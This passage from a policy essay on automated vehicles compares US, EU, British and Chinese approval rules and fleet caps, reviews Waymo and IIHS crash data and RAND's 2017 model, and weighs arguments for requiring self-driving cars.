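A different bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in February, would raise the limit from 2,500 to 90,000 exempt vehicles sold per maker each year and extend the exemption to five years. A maker could build 450,000 vehicles under one exemption, compared with 5,000 today. NHTSA would have a year to decide on a complete application, and if it missed the deadline, the application would count as approved.

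General Motors' experience with the Origin shows why companies want a deadline, but automatic approval is a poor way to enforce one. Brooks objected that a maker could get its exemption just because NHTSA ran out of time, even without showing that its vehicles were as safe as ordinary ones. NHTSA has missed most of the deadlines Congress has set for its rules, and it could easily miss deadlines for exemptions too. A law could instead require the agency to explain a late decision publicly, or let the applicant ask a court to order a decision.

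None of this was law by early December 2026. A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act 12 to 11 in February, after Representative Debbie Dingell, who had helped write it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. The full Energy and Commerce Committee passed the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act 48 to 1 on May 21. According to Legis1, Representative Bob Latta withdrew an amendment on automated vehicles that day, after the committee's leaders promised to return to the subject over the summer. Peters and colleagues report that the bill the committee passed has no major provisions on automated vehicles, so the cap of 90,000 may have been dropped.

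House leaders planned to combine the vehicle bill with a $580 billion highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which also contains the truck framework. Another committee passed the highway bill by 62 votes to 2 in May, but the full House had not passed it. Congress extended the existing transportation law only to December 11 (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). The Democrats then won the House in November. Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the transportation committee, has said he won't start over, though campaigners want him to (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when the new members take their seats in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

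### Approval before launch

The European Union extended type approval to fully automated vehicles in 2022 through Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. Before launch, a maker must give the approval authority its safety concept and hazard analysis. The authority audits the company's safety management and has the vehicle tested on a track and on public roads. After launch, the maker must report serious incidents and the system's performance.

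The first European rules also covered only a few uses, which were shuttles and robotaxis within a set area, vehicles running between fixed points, and automated parking. The EU placed fully automated cars under its rules for small production runs, which allow 1,500 cars of each type a year. In March 2025 the European Commission announced plans to loosen this limit, starting with automated parking. Each country still decides where approved vehicles may drive. Under a 2021 law, Germany also requires a human supervisor who can shut the system down remotely, and approval of each operating area.

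Many of the technical rules come from the United Nations body that wrote the regulation on software updates. Its Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, at first let a car drive itself only on motorways and similar roads, in its lane and at up to 60 kilometers (37 miles) per hour. Its members later raised the limit to 130 kilometers (81 miles) per hour and allowed lane changes. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval in December 2021, at the lower speed, and three years later the German authority raised the company's limit to 95 kilometers (59 miles) per hour. In January 2026 a UN working group agreed on draft rules for automated driving in general and sent them for a vote in June. The draft would require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer, tests, and monitoring of vehicles in use.

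Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Transport Secretary may authorize a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally without human supervision. The principles that define "safely" must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A company must take responsibility for the vehicle's driving, and a person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for it.

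A British authorization also continues to bind the company after the sale. If the vehicle stops meeting the test, perhaps because of a software update, the government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorization. American new-vehicle standards have no equivalent. The British government aims to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. It has created an interim permit for pilot taxi and bus services, which also need the consent of local licensing authorities.

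China approves particular models for particular roads. In November 2023, the industry ministry and three other agencies invited companies to apply for a pilot program, and they chose nine groups in 2024. In December 2025 the ministry approved the first two cars for Level 3 driving, in which a human must be ready to take over. A Changan sedan could drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 kilometers (31 miles) per hour on certain roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox at up to 80 kilometers (50 miles) per hour in Beijing. At first only designated companies, not private buyers, could operate the cars. Cities license robotaxis separately, usually starting with a few vehicles in one district. The ministry has also drafted compulsory national standards for driver assistance and automated driving, which would replace some case-by-case decisions with common tests.

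| Place | Who gives permission | What they examine | What they cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, car with ordinary controls | Some states, for use on the road | No federal test of driving | No federal cap |
| US, car without required controls | NHTSA, by exemption | Whether it is as safe as a complying car | 2,500 a year per maker |
| US, House bills as introduced | NHTSA, for exemptions only | Safety case, if NHTSA asks for it | 90,000 a year per maker |
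| European Union | Approval authority, then national authorities | Safety documents, company audit, track and road tests | 1,500 a year per type under the small-series rules, and places |
| Britain, full system | Transport Secretary | Safe and legal driving | Places and conditions |
| China | Industry ministry, then cities | Each model and its trial results | Models, roads, speeds and often fleet size |

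A company can launch an automated vehicle fastest in the United States if the vehicle has a steering wheel. The European and Chinese systems are slower, but an official examines how the vehicle drives before the public encounters it. This examination doesn't guarantee safety, because the authority sees the same limited evidence as the company, and a later update can change how the vehicle drives.

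### Ceilings and floors

The House's 2017 bill would have capped exempt vehicles at 25,000 per maker in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in each of the next two. The 1984 phase-in of passive restraints also rose in yearly steps, but it set the minimum percentage of each maker's cars that had to have the equipment.

Regulators set a floor when they have already decided that a device works and makers need time to redesign their cars. They set a ceiling when they don't yet know whether it works, so that a mistake harms fewer people while they gather evidence. A lower ceiling limits the damage but also produces less evidence, so regulators have to balance the two when they choose its size.

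The EU's rules suggest an indicative target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of automated driving. To be 95 percent confident that a system meets this target, a regulator would need about 30 million hours without a death (because e^(−3) is about 5 percent). In the table, each vehicle is assumed to drive ten hours a day, and the last column shows what would happen if the system were ten times as dangerous as the target.

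| Vehicles on the road | Hours driven a year | Time to reach 30 million hours | Deaths a year if ten times too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 5.5 million | 5.5 years | 5 |
| 2,500 | 9.1 million | 3.3 years | 9 |
| 90,000 | 329 million | 5 weeks | 330 |

Even a small fleet would quickly reveal a very bad system, because with 1,500 vehicles the first death would probably come within a few months. But confirming that a good system is as safe as the target would take more than five years with a fleet of that size, and the software would change many times before then. Regulators can shorten the wait by counting injuries and less serious crashes, which are far more common, though a system that rarely causes small crashes might still cause a few terrible ones.

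This favors a cap that starts low and rises as the evidence improves. The 2017 bill would have raised the cap on a fixed schedule, regardless of crash records. The 2026 proposal would allow 90,000 vehicles from the first year. That is only about 0.6 percent of annual American sales, but more than 20 times the number of robotaxis in Waymo's largest recall this year. NHTSA would have to be confident in an untried vehicle before letting its maker build that many.

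Caps on places and conditions limit what a company can learn about safety outside them. A company that may drive only in one dry city puts nobody elsewhere at risk, but it learns nothing about snow, so its good record is weak evidence that its vehicles would be safe in Minneapolis. Mercedes's speed limit in Germany is a better model in this respect, because it was raised in steps small enough for earlier experience to be relevant. A regulator could allow driving in new cities and weather in similarly small steps, beginning each time with a small fleet.

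Local politicians may also want caps for reasons other than safety. A November 2026 bill in Washington, D.C., would have limited each operator to 200 vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). It would also have let rideshare drivers bargain collectively and set a deadline for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The bill stalled in committee amid arguments over jobs as well as safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). Crash data can help a city decide when to raise a cap set for safety, but not how many taxi jobs to protect.

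A cap would have been useful for passenger airbags, which reached most new cars before investigators saw the pattern of child deaths. If NHTSA had limited them to 10 percent of new cars in the early 1990s, fewer children would have died, and the agency could have changed its test before most cars had the forceful design. But some adults whom the airbags saved would have died. Any cap on a technology that saves lives has this effect, and more people die the longer the regulator keeps the cap after it has the evidence it needs.

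## Should automated driving be required on new cars, or in all traffic?

Some lawyers and philosophers have argued for making automated driving compulsory, though governments are still deciding how many automated vehicles to allow. A law to do this could require every new car to be able to drive itself, require people to use that ability, or ban human drivers from some or all roads.

A rule requiring new cars to be able to drive themselves would work like the airbag rule. It would apply to carmakers and affect only new cars, whose owners could still choose to drive. A rule requiring people to let the car drive would be more like a seat-belt law. It would apply to the driver on every trip, but only in cars that had the system. A ban on human driving in an area would resemble London's emission zone. It would affect cars of every age at once, including those whose owners have no way to add automation.

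### The case for a requirement

*Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?*, a 2016 column on the legal commentary site Justia Verdict, considers a future in which automated cars dominate the roads. The columnist asks whether the law should still let people drive if automated cars are ten, a hundred or a thousand times less likely to have a serious crash. The argument for a ban is that it "would save many lives and avert many more serious injuries." Two automated cars about to collide could also coordinate almost instantly to avoid the crash, while an automated car facing a human driver can control only itself.

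Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard of Monash University reach the same conclusion in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017). They argue that selling driverless cars is unethical as long as the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Once the cars are less dangerous to other people, "the human driver will be the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", because driving yourself, like driving drunk, exposes those people to a risk you could easily avoid.

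Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to push the law toward requiring automated driving. Someone hurt by a human driver could argue that the driver was negligent to take the wheel when the car could have driven itself, or that the maker was negligent to offer manual control. But they doubt that any government could soon ban all human driving, because most people would still own older cars. They think governments are more likely to require new cars to drive themselves, with no manual option, or to forbid people from manually driving cars that can drive themselves.

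In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016), Bhargava and Berkey argue that a ban on making, selling and buying new conventional cars would be justified under certain plausible conditions. They compare such a ban to compulsory vaccination, which also protects other people.

All these arguments depend on automated cars being much safer than human drivers. None of the writers could check that in 2016 or 2017, because no large driverless service existed.

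### What driverless fleets have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to data Waymo (2026) released in September, they had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95 percent fewer that killed or seriously injured someone, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

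The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also assumes that the police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent. The comparison of serious crashes doesn't use the correction. Neither comparison adjusts for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

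The table shows the main types of injury crash.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

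Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because the other driver usually causes them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analyzed federal reports from all operators of automated vehicles. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 23). For human-driven vehicles, the two numbers are equal.

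The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had about 3, compared with 58 for human drivers. A standard calculation of how much small counts vary by chance gives a 95 percent interval of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or a reduction of 85 to 99 percent. The interval is narrower for injury crashes of any severity, at 79 to 85 percent, because there were more of them (about 183, compared with 1,024 for human drivers). Neither interval allows for errors in the human benchmark.

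The results have also been stable. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin analyzed Waymo's data on nearly 100 million miles and found 91 percent fewer serious crashes and 80 percent fewer injury crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025).

Waymo has a stake in these results, but an independent study found broadly similar ones. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The results ranged from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 35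 percent fewer.

Robotaxis often drive empty, which also lowers their injury rate. Jang found that about half of the driverless vehicles in crashes had no passenger, which explained about 42 percent of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injured someone. Privately owned automated cars would usually have someone inside, so they might prevent a smaller share of injuries. But empty cars can't explain most of Waymo's record, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82 percent, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

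The human average also includes old cars without modern safety equipment, while a mandate would apply to new ones. Researchers at the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those of human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86 percent fewer claims for property damage and 90 percent fewer for injuries. New cars have improved since then, particularly in automatic braking, so the difference may now be smaller.

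The main limitation is that nearly all of this evidence concerns one company. Other operators have to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Too few miles to compare deaths

Waymo includes deaths in its count of serious crashes but doesn't compare death rates separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough. The American death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At a rate of 1.25, human drivers would have had about 3.4 deaths in 271.3 million miles. If a driverless fleet had two deaths over the same distance, its true death rate could plausibly be anywhere from 93 percent below the human rate to more than double it.

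If driverless cars prevent 80 percent of deaths, about 550 million miles of driving would probably be enough to show it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025. Waymo has recently been driving about 100 million miles every six months, so it could reach 550 million in late 2027. Showing a reduction of only 20 percent would take about 6 billion miles. The death rate on city streets also differs from the national average, so a proper comparison needs a local benchmark.

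A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but this is worth checking because early airbags saved adults and killed children.

### What RAND expected in 2017

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (RAND, 2017) describes the best-known attempt to calculate how many lives would be lost by delaying automated cars. RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modeled road deaths in 500 scenarios. In one, people could buy automated cars in 2020 that were 10 percent safer than the average driver. The cars became about 90 percent safer by 2035, accounted for 80 percent of miles after 40 years, and saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators waited until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which saved 580,000 lives. In the full report, *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves found no scenario in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long run.

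The assumption about sales was far too optimistic. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but the company owned the cars. In July 2026, IIHS reported that the automation widely sold to the public still needed a human to watch the road. Waymo's total mileage so far is less than 0.01 percent of what Americans drive in a year.

The assumption about safety was too pessimistic, at least for Waymo. Its cars had about 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million miles, so regulators haven't had to choose between allowing automated cars that are barely better than human drivers and waiting a long time for good ones. Kalra and Groves also expected cars to improve faster the more they drove. Waymo's injury record has barely changed since then, although the company has also moved into new cities.

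In its press release *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), RAND also repeated its earlier argument that road testing could not prove automated cars safe before launch, because it would take decades. That still looks right for deaths, but a few years of service were enough to measure injuries.

Kalra warned that a backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry, so she favored launching somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. California's suspension of Cruise in 2023 badly damaged that company, but Waymo kept growing. (Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, the delivery-robot company. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the report.)

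The RAND model supports allowing automated cars early, which is different from requiring them. People who buy a car that is 10 percent safer choose it themselves, but a government would need stronger evidence to require everyone to use one.

### Places, weather and cost

Waymo's record comes from city streets in places with little snow, and its cars have driven few miles on freeways. Sparrow and Howard's argument assumes a car that can handle North American or European cities and paved country roads. No system has shown that it can do this everywhere, so their conditions for a general ban on human driving aren't met.

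A government could require automation only where it works. That approach works for a ban on human driving in part of a city, but it works poorly for a rule on new cars, because carmakers sell the same models everywhere. A buyer in rural Montana would pay for equipment that might never work on the local roads.

Nobody knows what a system as good as Waymo's would cost in an ordinary private car. Suppose it added $10,000 to each of the 16 million vehicles sold in a year, or $160 billion in total. If the cars drove themselves on every trip and prevented 80 percent of road deaths, each year's vehicles would save roughly 29,000 lives over their time on the road, at about $5.5 million per life. That would be a reasonable price even without counting the injuries prevented. If people let the cars drive for only a quarter of their travel, the cost would rise to about $22 million per life. The higher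 price would also delay the benefit, because more people would keep their old cars. By NHTSA's estimate of how buyers respond to prices, a 20 percent increase on a $50,000 car would cut sales by about 8 percent.

### The freedom to drive

The Verdict columnist takes objections based on freedom seriously. Some people enjoy driving, and others would feel anxious in a car they can't control, even if it's safer. The law lets people who are afraid of flying travel by road, although flying is safer. It also lets people climb mountains and buy a car that is "safe enough" rather than the safest on the market.

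The columnist replies that "safe enough" changes as technology improves. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, but hardly anyone would now defend selling a car without them. The stronger reply is that bad driving also kills pedestrians and people in other cars, who haven't agreed to the risk. A motorcyclist who refuses a helmet has a better claim to be left alone than a driver who refuses a much safer way of driving.

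Dakota Digital Academy's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles* argues that it takes more evidence to show that buying any other car is wrong than to show that buying a self-driving car is right. It calls the claim that buying any other car is wrong "an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence". A companion article, *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers*, lists factors that bear on whether a risk is acceptable, including consent and whether a less risky alternative exists. Consent can be a reason for or against a requirement, since a pedestrian may not want to trust a human driver and a passenger may not want to trust the software.

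Requiring automated driving could also be unfair to careful drivers. Sparrow and Howard point out that a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most fatal crashes, so a car that is safer than the average driver may be more dangerous than most drivers. Suppose 10 percent of drivers cause half of all crashes. The other 90 percent would then crash 56 percent as often as the average driver. A car 10 percent safer than average would be about 60 percent more dangerous than these drivers, and forcing them to use it would be hard to defend. A car 80 percent safer than average would still have 64 percent fewer crashes than they do. If Waymo's results hold more widely, this objection is much weaker than it was in 2017, although Waymo has no crash-rate comparison with sober, attentive drivers alone.

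Freedom may matter more politically than these arguments suggest. Speed limiters would also protect other people and are far cheaper, yet voters have never demanded them. Sparrow and Howard answer that drivers see a limiter as a restriction but automation as an improvement, because it frees them from a chore. That is plausible while automation is optional. A law that took away the steering wheel would feel much more like a restriction, and in 1974 Americans rejected the seat-belt interlock, which restricted them much less.

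### One fault in many cars

Sparrow and Howard note that cars running the same software effectively have the same driver. A software fault can therefore affect every car in the same situation, whereas a human driver's mistake affects one car. Waymo's software fault involving school buses was in about 3,000 vehicles. If a mandate led to a market dominated by two or three large suppliers, the same kind of fault could be in tens of millions.

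In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), the Carnegie Mellon University engineer warned Congress that computers can fail badly in situations they weren't trained for. Driverless cars had run over fire hoses and dragged downed power lines along a street. He also expected frequent software updates to overwhelm NHTSA's recall system.

A company can correct a software fault in all its cars, while human drivers keep making the same mistakes. Makers could also send each update to a small share of cars first. These precautions would make a shared fault less likely to cause many crashes, but they wouldn't help if a cyberattack or a network failure forced all the cars to stop. People could still drive cars with manual controls in such an emergency, which is a good reason not to combine a requirement for automation with a ban on steering wheels.

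### Cheaper equipment first

Koopman also told Congress that other measures could save lives more cost-effectively than automated driving. He recommended automatic emergency braking that protects pedestrians, lane-departure prevention, stricter monitoring of drivers who use partial automation, better roads and measures against drunk driving. He said no independent data showed that automated driving improved safety. IIHS has since provided such data for Waymo's crashes and injuries, but his point about cost still holds. NHTSA expects Standard No. 127, its automatic emergency braking rule, to cost about $22 per car, or roughly $1 million per life saved.

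Waymo answers that society can do both, and that driver assistance can't achieve as much. Automatic braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. It therefore prevents about one crash in eight, while Waymo prevents about four in five injury crashes.

Both arguments are sound. Automated driving could prevent more crashes per car, but driver assistance is much closer to being ready for every new car. The government has just proposed delaying a $22 requirement because cars can't reliably pass the test, so it can't reasonably require a far more difficult system.

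However, driver assistance that steers is a poor intermediate step. Koopman calls it a convenience feature. Sparrow and Howard argue that if a system is 99.9 percent reliable, people stop watching the road, and may then need from 2 to more than 30 seconds to understand what is happening. A safety requirement should therefore cover either warnings and emergency braking, which leave the human driving, or a system that needs no supervision.

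### How far the airbag comparison holds

| | Airbags, 1984 | Stability control, 2007 | Automated driving, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable standard | Crash test with dummies | Steering test | No federal driving test |
| Proven benefit | Mostly predictions | Crash records for many models | Crash records, mostly for one company |
| Ready supply | Very few cars | About 29% of new vehicles | Mainly robotaxis |
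| Works without the user's help | Yes | Yes | Only if someone turns it on |
| Easy to correct after sale | No | Sometimes | Software yes, missing hardware no |

The most immediate legal obstacle is that the 1966 Act requires objective tests, and automated driving has no measurable standard. In *Automated Driving Meets Regulation* (Mobility Engineering, 2016), the lawyer Daniel Malone and the consultant John Creamer proposed federal standards only for cars whose makers chose to install an automated system. NHTSA could use such standards to develop its tests and learn whether cars that pass them are also safe on the road, before deciding whether to require the system on every car.

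The evidence that automated driving reduces injuries is in some ways better than the evidence for airbags was in 1984, when NHTSA relied on predictions that turned out to be too high. Waymo's reduction in injuries was measured in real traffic. But a mandate would apply to every carmaker, including those that would install the cheapest system that passes. Waymo has a good system, maintains its cars itself and chooses where they drive, so its record is little evidence of how well a cheap system would work on a ten-year-old car with dirty sensors.

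Supply is a bigger problem than it was for either earlier technology. Waymo's largest recall this year covered 3,871 vehicles, and Americans buy more than ten times that many new vehicles every day. Carmakers that couldn't develop their own system would have to buy one from a competitor, which could charge a high price. Airbags were also rare in 1984, but carmakers could meet that year's rule with automatic seat belts instead.

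Automated driving also depends on the user in a way that airbags don't, because it protects people only when the owner lets it drive. Detachable automatic seat belts had the same weakness, and carmakers might again choose the cheapest system that complied, even if owners rarely used it. A law requiring people to use the system would address this, but police would need a way to tell whether the person or the system was driving. Removing the manual controls would solve the problem completely, as Sparrow and Howard suggest, but human driving would then gradually end as old cars wore out.

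Mistakes in software are easier to correct after the sale than mistakes in airbags. Other effects of a mandate would be much harder to reverse. A software update can't add a steering wheel to a car built without one, and people who rarely drive will lose the skill or never learn it.

### A rule that starts in 2035

In 2015 the Highway Loss Data Institute expected stability control to reach 95 percent of registered vehicles 21 years after it was required on every new car. If automated driving were required on every new car starting in 2035 and spread at the same pace, it would reach 95 percent in about 2056, or in 2058 by the institute's newer forecast.

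Even that is probably too early. Many cars already had stability control before the rule covered every new one, but hardly any private cars today can drive themselves without supervision. Automated driving would be similarly common by 2035 only if millions of people bought it before then.

The benefits would begin long before 2056. With normal turnover, the share of cars with the system would reach half between about 2044 and 2048, and a law requiring people to use it could apply to those cars immediately. A national ban on human driving would be much harder then. In 2045, even if owners had always scrapped the oldest cars first, about 130 million cars would still need a human driver. Buying them back at the average Cash for Clunkers payment would cost about $550 billion.

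A city could restrict human driving in its center much sooner, because robotaxis could serve people whose own cars weren't automated. The city would need enough robotaxis, buses and trains to carry everyone who now drives there.
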